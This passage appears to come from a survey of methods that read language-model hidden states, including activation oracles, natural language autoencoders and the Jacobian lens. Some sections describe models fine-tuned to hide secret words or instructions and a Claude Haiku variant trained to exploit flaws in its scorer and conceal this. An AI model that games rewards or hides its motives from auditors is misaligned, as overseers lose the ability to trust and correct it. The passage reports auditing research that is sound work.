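Patching a hidden state into a model that hasn't been trained to read it gives the model an input unlike those it was trained on, so the results depend heavily on the prompt and the layers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that a copy of a model without such training wrote nonsense when a state from the model's middle or later layers replaced a token's embedding. A model can learn to read these inputs by training on many hidden states paired with text it should produce about them.

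Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced this kind of training in 2024 under the name LatentQA. In their data, a system prompt tells an assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and a conversation follows. A copy of the model receives hidden states from part of this text and learns to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The system prompt determines the right answer, so nobody has to work out what the states contain. Other projects trained models on similarly narrow subjects, such as what a model believes about its user, and tested them mostly on those same subjects.

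### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried to train one model that could answer any question about a hidden state. An oracle starts as a copy of the model under study, and training adjusts a small set of added weights. Its prompt contains the layer number, one placeholder per hidden state and a question, as in "Layer 18: ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the state h at each placeholder becomes

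h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where v is the hidden state to be read. If h is (3, 4), with length 5, and v is (0, 20), the formula shrinks v to (0, 5) and the result is (3, 9). States from different layers can differ greatly in length, and this rescaling gives them all the same weight.

LatentQA overwrote the placeholder's state instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried overwriting after the second layer, the states at the placeholders grew to 100,000 times their normal length during training. Adding leaves a trace of the placeholder "?" in the sum, like the leftover "x" that interfered with Patchscopes, but an oracle can learn to ignore it.

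The training set has about one million examples of three kinds.

| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to produce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | The tokens just before or after the ones whose states it receives |
| Classification | 336,000 | Yes or no, for example on whether a statement is true |
| LatentQA | 64,000 | Answers about the assistant's instructions |

The states come from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the model. Training took about 10 GPU hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B.

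### Models with something to hide

The main tests use models that other researchers fine-tuned to conceal information. The oracles were trained only on states from the original models, and the secrets did not appear in readable form in the prompts.

In the Taboo test, each of 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B gives hints about a secret word without stating it. Given the hidden states from a prompt demanding the word, the oracle identified it in 21% of cases. The best earlier method that used the model's internals, which was based on the logit lens, identified it in 4%. In another test, Llama-3.3-70B follows encoded instructions without revealing them. The oracle recovered 59% of these instructions, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. In a third test, Gemma behaves as though it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. The oracle identified the gender correctly 97% of the time, compared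 with about 50% for guessing.

The earlier methods needed up to four separately tuned steps per task, while the oracle needed one question, which Karvonen and colleagues chose from two by comparing their results on validation prompts. A method that doesn't look inside the model at all did better than the oracle on one of the three tasks. In this method, researchers began the user's message with words such as "The secret is" and let the model finish it.

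The choice of token position can matter as much as the method. An oracle trained only on LatentQA data named 4.4% of the Taboo words when it received the states from the whole prompt, and 21.6% when it received only the state where the assistant's turn begins. An auditor who doesn't know the secret has no easy way to find the best position.

In a harder test, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the biographies of 100 fictional people, gave states from "My name is" followed by a name to the oracle, and asked it for details such as a favourite food. Accuracy on the open models rose from about 5% without training to about 14%. The test may understate what the oracles can do, because the fine-tuned models were themselves unreliable on these facts, answering over 80% of open questions correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions.

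Variety in the training data helped, and the full mixture gave the best result in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test. On Qwen3-8B, a mixture with context prediction beat one without it on most tests even when both had 400,000 examples, so the improvement did not come only from having more data. Training on LatentQA alone still came close to the best earlier internal methods on all three secret-keeping tests.

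### Early layers fall outside the training data

Karvonen and colleagues also varied the depth of the states they gave to a trained oracle. On classification questions, the oracle did about equally well with states from the three depths used in training and from two that weren't, 33% and 66%. It did much worse with states from the start of the model and from 10% depth. On the secret-keeping tests, states from 50% depth worked better than those from 75%.

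They suggest two reasons for the poor results on early states. Early states may contain less of the relevant information, and the oracle wasn't trained on them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but training another oracle on early states would be a simple way to test them. Patchscopes often recovered a subject's attributes from states in the first half of a model, so an oracle's failure on an early state is weak evidence that the state contains no relevant information.

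### Better data and more layers

Oracles often give vague answers or invent details, and they rarely express doubt because they weren't trained to. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) attributes these problems partly to the LatentQA data. Its questions are often about details of a complicated prompt that may not be recoverable from the states provided, so an oracle can only improve its score by guessing.

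Their replacement starts from the written reasoning of the model under study. Another language model splits this reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part, such as whether the studied model is about to abandon its current approach. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its hidden states.

AObench is a set of 11 evaluations built to measure progress. One checks whether an oracle's answer changes when the same tokens come from a different context. Others cover invented details, vagueness, hidden words and numbers, and whether the model is about to revise its reasoning. Scores are adjusted so that zero means chance performance.

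Together, the changes raised the average score on Qwen3-8B from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions made the largest difference, raising the score to 0.310 on their own. Using text the model had written instead of web pages for the context-prediction task raised it to 0.274. Reading layer 22 of 36 instead of layer 18 added about 0.025, and reading layers 21 to 25 together added about 0.05. Doubling the strength of the injected states made little difference overall, but raised the score for avoiding false statements from 79% to 85%.

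Bauer and colleagues see substantial gains in usability but marginal gains in capability. That assessment seems fair, since oracles given extra training on narrow tasks matched linear probes but never clearly beat them.

Some of the oracles' apparent failures came from how people tested them. On a test for sycophancy, the original Qwen oracle answered "No" to almost every question, so its accuracy was 50%. Its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" still ranked a sycophantic case above an honest one 83% of the time. When asked why a model was about to change course, the oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last hidden state and 2.10 when given the last 50.

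Repeated sampling also improves accuracy. A single answer on a Taboo test was right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten answers had to agree, 94.3% of the agreed answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold.

### Natural language autoencoders

Training an oracle on questions requires known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this requirement with a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two fine-tuned copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a hidden state h and writes a description of it. The reconstructor then produces an estimate ĥ of h from the description alone. If ĥ is close to h, the description must have carried much of the information in h.

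Before the main training, both models need a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a passage and lists the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce this list from the hidden state at the end of the passage, and the reconstructor learns to produce the state from the list. The main training then repeats these steps:

1. Collect a batch of hidden states from one layer of the original model.
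2. Have the verbalizer write several descriptions of each state.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description into a vector ĥ, and give the description a reward of −‖h − ĥ‖².
4. Adjust the verbalizer so that it favours the descriptions with higher rewards.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce its error on the same descriptions.

Gradients can't pass through the verbalizer's output because it is a sequence of separate words, so training it requires reinforcement learning, which works from rewards alone. A penalty also discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its earlier way of writing.

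Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every state to length 1 and measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average state. If states lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and 0.15 from their reconstructions, the result is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Always guessing the average state would score zero. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8.

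A description could score well and still leave out a concept on which the answer depends, because the part of the state that mattered most in the Jacobian lens experiments accounted for less than 10% of the variance. A score of 0.7 does not mean that the description contains 70% of the facts in the state.

The method also needs a lot of compute. On Gemma-3-27B, the main training took 1.5 days on 16 GPUs, or 576 GPU hours, and raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71. An oracle for Gemma-2-9B, a third of the size, took about 12 GPU hours. Each description is hundreds of tokens long, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every position in a text of more than about ten thousand tokens.

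### Are the descriptions useful?

No part of the reward measures whether the descriptions are readable or true. In early runs without the warm start, the text sometimes became garbled while the reconstructions improved. With the warm start, the descriptions stayed readable, although the writing got worse as training went on. Translating the descriptions into French or shuffling their points barely affected reconstruction, so the two models do not seem to rely much on a private code.

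On tests with known answers, descriptions from three Claude models became more informative during training, but some of the gains were small. For Opus 4.6, accuracy on classification questions rose from 83% to 86%.

The reconstructor also lets researchers test a description by editing it. In the couplet about a carrot and a starving rabbit, the description of Opus 4.6's state at the line break mentioned "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit words to mouse words, rebuilt a vector from each version and added the difference to the model's activations as it ran. About half the time, the second line then ended in "mouse" or "house". Overwriting the state with the rebuilt vector instead had no effect on Opus 4.6, perhaps because the plan also exists at other layers or positions. Adding a vector built from the word "mouse" could make that word more likely even if the original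 state held no plan.

Another experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the hidden state, then adding the resulting difference to that state, made odd answers much more common, even though the edit contained no number.

One audit examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Investigating agents with an autoencoder could find the cause without access to the training data. Agents with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits states into learned features, did not reliably do so. The result depended on depth, because an autoencoder trained on states from just before the model's midpoint revealed the motive, while others trained on states from two-thirds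 of the way through revealed only particular habits it produced. The verbalizer had also started as a copy of the altered model, so its own weights contained the information the model had learned to hide.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested for information that a model has but cannot report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and an essayist's native language. With nearly all of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own hidden states than when it read the text itself.

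### Reading fine-tuned versions of the model

Auditors will often want to examine a fine-tuned version of a model, and training a new autoencoder for each version would take a lot of compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that an existing autoencoder transfers well to fine-tuned versions, but they did not study this closely. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) measured transfer on 20 Taboo versions of each of four open models. The table shows how far fine-tuning moved the states on Taboo prompts, in units of the usual spread between neutral prompts. It also shows how the variance explained changed on Taboo and neutral prompts.

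| Model | Shift, Taboo prompts | Change in variance explained, Taboo prompts | Change in variance explained, neutral prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | +0.101 | +0.091 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.263 | −0.019 | +0.045 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.516 | −0.045 | +0.048 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.720 | −0.309 | −0.075 |

The autoencoders trained on the original models also worked well on the fine-tuned ones, except for Llama, whose states fine-tuning had changed the most. Llama's score started higher, though, and even after the drop it was about the same as the original Qwen model's. Where scores rose, fine-tuning may have made the states easier to predict. It is unlikely that an autoencoder represents the fine-tuned model better than the one it was trained on.

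These are light modifications. On Qwen2.5-Coder, which received over 5.5 trillion further tokens of mostly code-related training, the original autoencoder was no longer usable.

A good reconstruction could still miss the one thing that fine-tuning changed. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, therefore checked whether unmodified verbalizers named the secret words of 12 Taboo models. The verbalizers did so at 14% to 27% of positions. The researchers also compared versions of the same model on identical text, so any difference in how often the descriptions named each word had to come from the hidden states. The descriptions named a version's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another version's word at no more than 2.8%.

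### Known answers or a rebuilt vector

An oracle learns to give the answer a researcher expects, which usually comes from the text, whether or not the hidden state contains it. A reconstruction objective uses the hidden state itself as the target, so it can use any text without labels. The context-prediction task that makes up most of an oracle's training data needs no labels either.

A verbalizer's descriptions can also reveal something nobody thought to ask about. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the switch and before any obvious cue in the prompt. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. They argue that an unprompted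 mention is better evidence than an oracle's answer, because a question about Russian would suggest Russian.

Training rewards a verbalizer for mentioning a fact only if that fact helps rebuild the vector. Bazzani and Mossing followed nine evaluations through training, all of which improved during the first 100 steps. After that, scores for identifying a book's period and for describing how the model solved a mathematics problem declined, even as reconstruction kept improving. Quoting the input can also earn a high reward. In one experiment, a reconstructor given the last 12 tokens of the original text instead of a description explained 64% of the variance.

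Rewarding accuracy directly is difficult too. When Bazzani and Mossing used a language model to penalise false claims throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer false claims but became vague. Applying the penalty only in the last 50 steps made the claims more accurate without making much else worse. They also gave the verbalizer states from 28 layers, while still reconstructing only one layer, and this helped it detect concepts that appear mainly in early layers.

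Blasi Núñez and colleagues compared both methods on three versions of Qwen2.5-7B that had been trained to give harmful advice. Each method received the differences between the altered and original models' hidden states, and an agent used its output to guess what the training had been about. On a scale from 1 to 5, the agent's guesses averaged 3.18 with the oracle and 2.67 with the autoencoder. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.80. An older method scored highest, at 3.55. It combines Patchscopes, the logit lens and steering, and needs no trained describer. The autoencoder's descriptions usually opened with the genre and format of a text, a pattern it learned in training, and mentioned the harmful subject only in passing.

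A model can also be trained on these objectives in sequence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned verbalizers from several stages of training on the LatentQA questions. All the resulting oracles outperformed one trained on the questions alone. But longer reconstruction training did not consistently help, and oracles first trained to reproduce the preceding tokens were often as good and took less compute to train. Small changes in the wording of a question moved the scores by up to 10%, so modest differences in score are weak evidence that one of these oracles is better than another.

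## Does the description come from the hidden state or from the model that writes it?

Suppose a model has learned that a fictional man called Mohammad Aziz comes from France. A verbalizer receives the model's hidden state after "My name is Mohammad Aziz" and writes that he comes from Pakistan. The verbalizer may have inferred the country from the name, using associations from its own training. In other cases, it may reconstruct the input text and answer from that, so the description contains only what a reader could work out from the text. It may also identify the state's content correctly but misdescribe its role, for example by calling it a plan when it only records what the prompt asked for.

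In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested for the first two problems. They call information privileged if someone can obtain it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

### Answering without a hidden state

Li and colleagues started with six kinds of question from earlier tests of verbalizers, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. They compared Patchscopes and a LatentQA-trained verbalizer with an ordinary copy of the same model, which received the input text and the question but no hidden state. The table shows average accuracy.

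| Method | Input | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patchscopes | one hidden state | 38% | 27% |
| Trained verbalizer | hidden states from the whole text | 64% | 61% |
| Ordinary model | the text itself | 64% | 68% |

The ordinary model did at least as well as both verbalizers. These questions can show whether a state has lost information about the text, but a high score is not evidence that a verbalizer reads anything beyond that information. The Patchscopes score was also unstable. Its average on the Llama test rose from 38% to 49% when the researchers ran the test in sequence instead of in parallel.

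They then tested text inversion by training a separate model to reproduce the input from layer 15 states. The model recovered the text almost word for word from the states at every position, but when given only the last state, it kept the structure and lost many details. For example, it changed "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" to "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Both are football grounds, so this reconstruction would still be enough to answer a question about the sport.

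An ordinary Llama model then answered the questions from the reconstructed texts. With the full reconstructions it averaged 64%, the same as the trained verbalizer. With the single-state reconstructions it averaged about 30%, compared with 38% for Patchscopes, which had one attempt for each target layer. Limited to one source layer and one target layer, Patchscopes fell to about 10%. So the states contain enough of the text to explain the scores on these questions, although this doesn't prove that the verbalizers work by reconstructing it.

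### Invented people

A better test needs facts that the model under study has learned but that neither the input text nor the verbalizer contains. Li and colleagues invented 72 people with six attributes each and fine-tuned models on about 36,000 biographies and interviews. In the plausible version, the attributes fit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The shuffled version reassigns the attributes, so Aziz becomes a skier from France. The fantasy version invents everything, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball.

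The input was always "My name is" followed by a name. The table shows accuracy for Llama.

| Version | Method | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Board game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible | Text only | 36% | 13% | 0% | 9% | 22% | 11% |
| Plausible | Patchscopes | 17% | 0% | 0% | 37% | 40% | 42% |
| Plausible | Trained verbalizer | 72% | 19% | 1% | 33% | 29% | 42% |
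| Shuffled | Text only | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 0% |
| Shuffled | Text only, many attempts | 3% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 19% | 19% |
| Shuffled | Patchscopes | 9% | 0% | 1% | 10% | 24% | 27% |
| Shuffled | Trained verbalizer | 3% | 3% | 0% | 6% | 8% | 1% |
| Fantasy | All three methods | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The trained verbalizer was reporting where someone with a given name would probably come from, whatever the model under study had learned. On the plausible people, it named the right country twice as often as the text-only model, which alone would suggest that it was reading the state. But on the shuffled people, its accuracy fell from 72% to 3%. When the researchers scored its answers about the shuffled model against the original, plausible countries, 94% were correct. With Ministral, accuracy on countries fell from 100% to 1%.

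Patchscopes scored 24% on the shuffled sports and 27% on the shuffled board games, while the text-only model scored 3% and 0%. But Patchscopes was counted as correct if a patch into any layer produced the answer, which gave it many chances to guess from a small set of common sports. Li and colleagues therefore asked the text-only model each question once for every layer in the verbalizer and counted it as correct if any of its answers was right. Its score rose to 19% on both. They attribute the remaining gap to long-winded answers that ran past the 20-token limit. That is plausible, but they did not test it, so the hidden states may still have made a small contribution.

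The zeros on the fantasy people are harder to interpret. The fine-tuned model had learned the facts about these people, since it could complete sentences about them with 50% to 92% accuracy, depending on the attribute. But it may not have retrieved those facts by the end of "My name is Gravos Brixuna". In a later experiment with 200 fantasy people and at most ten possible answers per attribute, a linear probe on the last state reached only 18% to 38% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing. Part of the failure may therefore be due to the states rather than the verbalizers.

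### When the verbalizer knows more than the model

Li and colleagues also ran the reverse test. They trained the verbalizer on facts about the fantasy people, then gave it states from an ordinary Llama model that had not been trained on them. The trained verbalizer still gave the "correct" attributes in 12% to 45% of cases, and Patchscopes in 24% to 50%. They argue that a faithful verbalizer should score zero. That standard is slightly too strict, since a lucky guess among ten answers is possible, but 45% on favourite foods is far more than luck would explain. The verbalizer probably decoded the name from the state and supplied the attributes from its own training.

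The answer can also come from the wording of the question. The researchers gave a trained verbalizer states from a text about New Zealand's fifty-cent coin. When they tentatively suggested in the question that the currency was the forint, the verbalizer answered that it was the New Zealand dollar, but when they insisted that it must be the shekel, the verbalizer answered that it was the shekel.

A verbalizer still needs some information from the state. When the researchers trained Ministral to read Llama's states, its accuracy averaged about 8%, and it gave Japan as the country of origin of paella. Ministral can answer most of these questions when given the text, so it presumably failed to identify the subject of the text from Llama's states. The researchers acknowledge that better training might fix this.

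### Facts in the weights but not in the text

The main reply to these results is that newer verbalizers sometimes recover facts that could not have come from the text or the verbalizer. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles got better with training at answering questions about fictional people whose biographies only the model under study had seen. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, but the improvement suggests that some of the information came from the states.

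Torrielli and colleagues ran a stronger test on three versions of a model, each hiding a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). All three were given the same text, which contained none of these words, yet the descriptions named a version's own word far more often than another version's. If the verbalizer had relied only on text inversion or its general knowledge, it would have given the same answer for all three versions.

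This result is compatible with the zeros on the fantasy people. A model trained to give hints about the moon probably represents the moon throughout the conversation, but a model that has memorised someone's favourite drink may retrieve it only when a question requires it. The two studies also used different kinds of verbalizer, so we can't tell how much of the difference in their results comes from the states.

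Other researchers have tried to make questions harder to answer from the text. When Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to change course, they also gave Qwen3-8B itself the full text and asked it the same question. The oracle scored higher than Qwen when the oracle received the last 50 states. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings, someone would learn the same thing by reading the model's written reasoning.

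The tests by Bazzani and Mossing on native languages and books' periods are less conclusive. Qwen3-8B did better with descriptions of its own states than with the text, but Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the evidence was in the text. The verbalizer also had extra training in describing texts, which the ordinary Qwen did not. A fairer comparison would use a copy of Qwen trained in the same way on the texts themselves.

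They also built a test whose correct answers depend on the model's behaviour. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When it answered that question incorrectly, the researchers removed the mark and checked whether the answer changed. A judge then used a description of the state at the mark to decide whether the mark had misled the model. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of the changes to the autoencoder helped. According to Bazzani and Mossing, later work by Karvonen and colleagues found that several methods, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than a reader of the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. The states may hold little information about what the model would have done if the prompt had been different.

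### Oracles that miss what they were trained on

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training verbalizers on the other model's states can make them worse, even though it might seem to supply any knowledge they lack. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", while giving hints about it. They then trained oracles on states from different versions and asked each oracle to name the hidden word. The table covers versions that hinted freely and had no ordinary conversations in their fine-tuning data.

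| States used to train the oracle | Exact word | Word or a close associate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the original model | 94% | 99% |
| From a version hiding another word | 71% | 86% |
| From a version hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The gap between the last two rows shows that the oracles did not just get worse overall. For a model trained to hide both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on the "leaf" version gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon". The "moon" oracle did the reverse. For versions trained to refuse any request for the secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

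Every oracle started from the original Qwen weights, so the oracles can't have inherited the secrecy from the altered models. More likely, almost every training state contained a trace of the hidden word, whatever the correct answer was, so an oracle could learn to ignore it as background. Bersia and Gaintseva did not identify the exact cause, but they narrowed down where it acts. Undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the missing word more than undoing it in any other range of layers.

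A linear probe could also identify the hidden word from states near the end of the oracle, far more often than the 20% expected from guessing. This suggests that information about the word reaches the oracle but not its answer. However, the probe might recognise which altered model the states came from without detecting the word itself, which weakens this evidence.

Here the oracle omits something that the state contains and that another oracle can report, whereas much of the criticism of verbalizers concerns things they make up. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent, especially if the oracle was trained on states from the model under investigation. Auditors can reduce the risk of missing a concept by also using an oracle trained on the original model.

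### Identifying a state without explaining it

A natural language autoencoder has to produce a description from which its reconstructor can rebuild the hidden state. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this tests only whether the description identifies the right state. They imagine a description with two claims, that the state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. Replacing the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would affect the reconstruction score only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt vector.

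Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured this effect in a published autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The test used the reconstructor to turn descriptions into vectors and compared how close each vector was to the real state. The original description's vector was closer than that of a description of another conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was instead a copy of the original with a single claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", the original was closer only 60.2% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, 47% to 73%, includes the 50% expected from chance.

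Changing one claim in the description increased the angle between the rebuilt vector and the real state by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light rewording that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. A description of another conversation increased it by 23.86 degrees. The reconstructor was therefore more sensitive to harmless changes of wording than to a false claim in otherwise identical text.

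The 60.2% may exaggerate the problem, because the test assumes that the original description is true. Autoencoders often invent details, and if the original claim was false, there is no reason for it to beat the altered one. The result also comes from one autoencoder and 35 conversations. Denamganaï tested only claims about what the conversation contained, not claims about what the model was planning, which matter most for oversight.

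Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed the method, found similar evidence when they deleted individual claims about the text and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, which suggests that the reconstruction score is somewhat sensitive to truth. But among false claims, deleting those related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the score rewards closeness to the subject, which true claims usually have.

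Fraser-Taliente and colleagues never treated a good reconstruction as proof that a description is accurate. They recommend looking for recurring themes and confirming them by other means, as they did in their case studies. Šekrst and Geld accept this but argue that the confirmation can support a weaker conclusion than the description does. For example, when descriptions suggested that a model believed it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente's team compared test conversations with real ones and steered the model towards and away from this state. The descriptions changed as expected, so some state does track the difference, but it could represent artificial wording or the format of a benchmark rather than a belief about being tested.

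Šekrst and Geld suggest listing claims about a state's role separately from the details that identify it, and marking those claims as hypotheses until an experiment on the model supports them. They would also publish the error rate for claims that someone can check against the text, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims that nobody can check. Denamganaï proposes that training also reward descriptions that distinguish true accounts from closely matched false ones.

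### Controls for a sound study

These results suggest four controls for any claim that a description comes from a hidden state.

1. **No state.** Ask the verbalizer the same question without the state, using the same number of attempts and the same scoring rule. Correct answers must then come from the question, the verbalizer's own knowledge or luck. On the shuffled sports, this kind of control accounted for most of the Patchscopes score.
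2. **A shuffled state.** Give the verbalizer a state from another text or another version of the model, and check whether the answer changes to match it. The most informative version keeps the text identical and changes only the model, as in the test with "moon", "ship" and "snow".
3. **The input text alone.** Give the text to a model that is at least as capable as the verbalizer and has had similar practice at answering such questions. Both need the same chance to give a complete answer, since a 20-token limit can penalise a model that knows the answer but takes too long to reach it.
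4. **An intervention on the described content.** Change what the description refers to in the running model, and check for a consequence that the edit doesn't directly contain. If a state represents Texas on the way to naming a capital, replacing Texas with California should change "Austin" to "Sacramento".

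## What do the methods show about early and middle layers?

The methods agree fairly well about the last few layers ("late" in this table), where hidden states mostly encode the next token. They disagree most about the first third of a model ("early").

| Method | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers | What it needs | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit lens | Noise or the input token | Some intermediate concepts | Next token | No training | Wrong coordinates |
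| Tuned lens | Rough guess at the output | The final answer | Next token | Ordinary text and the model's outputs | Skips intermediate steps |
| Linear shortcut | Rough guess at the output | Better guess at the output | Next token | Pairs of states from ordinary text | Relies on correlations |
| Jacobian lens | Mostly noise | Intermediate concepts | Next token | Derivatives averaged over 100 to 1,000 texts | Misses content with no consistent average effect |
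| Attention-head lens | Few clear patterns | Topical words | Topical words | Nothing, or ordinary text if trained | A trained lens can predict the output by itself |
| Patchscope | Names and words taking shape | Attributes, then the next token | Next token | A suitable prompt | Later layers add content |
| Future Lens | Weak guesses | Next few tokens, best near the middle | Next token | The model's own continuations | Guesses from the tokens in between |
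| Activation oracle | Poor answers | Answers to questions | Rarely tested | About a million examples | Guesses from the question |
| Natural language autoencoder | Rarely tested | Long descriptions | Rarely tested | Many states and a warm start | Invents details |

### The band where the Jacobian lens works

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives depth as a percentage, based on 25 evenly spaced layers. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens returns mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. Its readings are usually coherent from about 38% to 92% depth, then switch to the next token. Gurnee and colleagues call the middle band the workspace and locate it with several statistics.

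| Measure | First third | Middle band | Last few layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy at predicting the next token | near zero | rises slowly | jumps |
| Excess kurtosis of the scores | near zero | high | falls |
| Persistence across positions | near chance | high | falls towards chance |
| Dimensions the J-lens vectors fill | few | most | rises again |

Next-token accuracy is the share of positions where the model's top output token is among the lens's highest-ranked tokens. Excess kurtosis measures how much a few tokens stand out from the others. It is zero for scores that follow a bell curve and about 95 when one token in 100 scores 1 and the rest score 0. A value near zero therefore means the ranking looks like random noise.

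Persistence measures how often the lens's top token at one position matches its top token at nearby positions, minus the agreement expected if the positions were shuffled. A topic can last for many words, while the next token usually changes at every step. High persistence in the middle band therefore suggests that the lens is picking up something more abstract than next-token guesses.

Gurnee and colleagues also used centred kernel alignment to compare the geometry of the lens between layers. For each layer, they calculated how similar every word's J-lens vector is to every other word's, then compared these patterns across layers. Two layers match if, for example, "dog" is close to "cat" and far from "tax" in both, even if all the vectors have rotated. The layers fall into three blocks: the first third, a long middle block and a short final one. The change between blocks is more gradual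 in some models, and sampling only 25 layers makes it look sharper than it is.

The middle band isn't uniform either. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence, the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" first, then "nine", then "seven". Removing J-lens vectors also had different effects at the two ends of the band. Each prompt in that experiment implied something without naming it, such as France through croissants and the Louvre. One question asked for the country, and another asked for a country that the sentence did not describe.

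Removing the "France" vector late in the band, at 75–92% depth, made the model less likely to say "France" in answer to either question. Removing it at 38–54% depth barely affected the first question, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" in answer to the second, where it was supposed to avoid the word. Across 63 such items, the early part of the band seems to hold the concept for use in the task, while the late part prepares the model to say it.

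### A test that does not depend on the lens

These statistics all come from the lens, so a boundary at 38% could be the depth at which the lens starts working rather than the depth at which the model changes. To check, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model ambiguous words. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", they replaced the embedding of the final country name with a blend of two countries' embeddings:

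(1 − α) e_B + α e_A.

The experiment used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and increased α from 0 to 1. At each layer, it measured how far the blended state had moved along the line from the pure-B state to the pure-A state, as a share of the line's length and without using the lens. For example, if the pure states are 10 units apart and the blended state is 3 units along the line from the pure-B state, its share is 0.3.

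In early layers, the share changes fairly smoothly with α. From about 38% depth, it stays near 0 or 1 and switches abruptly between them. When the blend is as ambiguous as possible, most trials have a share near 0.5 in early layers, but in the middle of the model they cluster near 0 and near 1. The middle of the model therefore represents one country in each sentence rather than an average of the two.

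The test supports a change in processing, but not at exactly 38% depth. The range of α over which the share goes from 10% to 90% shrinks steeply between about 21% and 42% depth. Halfway through the model, the trials have clearly split into two groups in the J-space part of the state, while many are still near 0.5 in the rest.

Some of the early smoothness arises because the blended embedding, which changes smoothly with α by construction, remains part of the residual stream's sum. Suppose the contribution of the layers so far switches abruptly from one country to the other at α = 0.5. If their contribution along the line is as large as the embedding's, α must change by 0.6 to move the share from 10% to 90%. If it is three times as large, 0.2 is enough. The transition looks sharper in the second case although the switch is equally abrupt, so the model may select a country somewhat earlier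 than the measurement suggests.

One more piece of evidence comes from the model's weights alone, without the lens. Near the start of the middle band, the directions that MLP neurons write to line up with the weights of the next layer's attention heads more than random directions do. The effect is moderate and fades soon afterwards.

### The same prompts through three lenses

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the Jacobian, logit and tuned lenses. One of their prompts is a two-step question with the answer "red" and the unstated intermediate step "Mars". The Jacobian lens shows "color" early in the middle band, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red", but before 58% depth it returns fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% depth onwards, though "Mars" can appear lower in its list.

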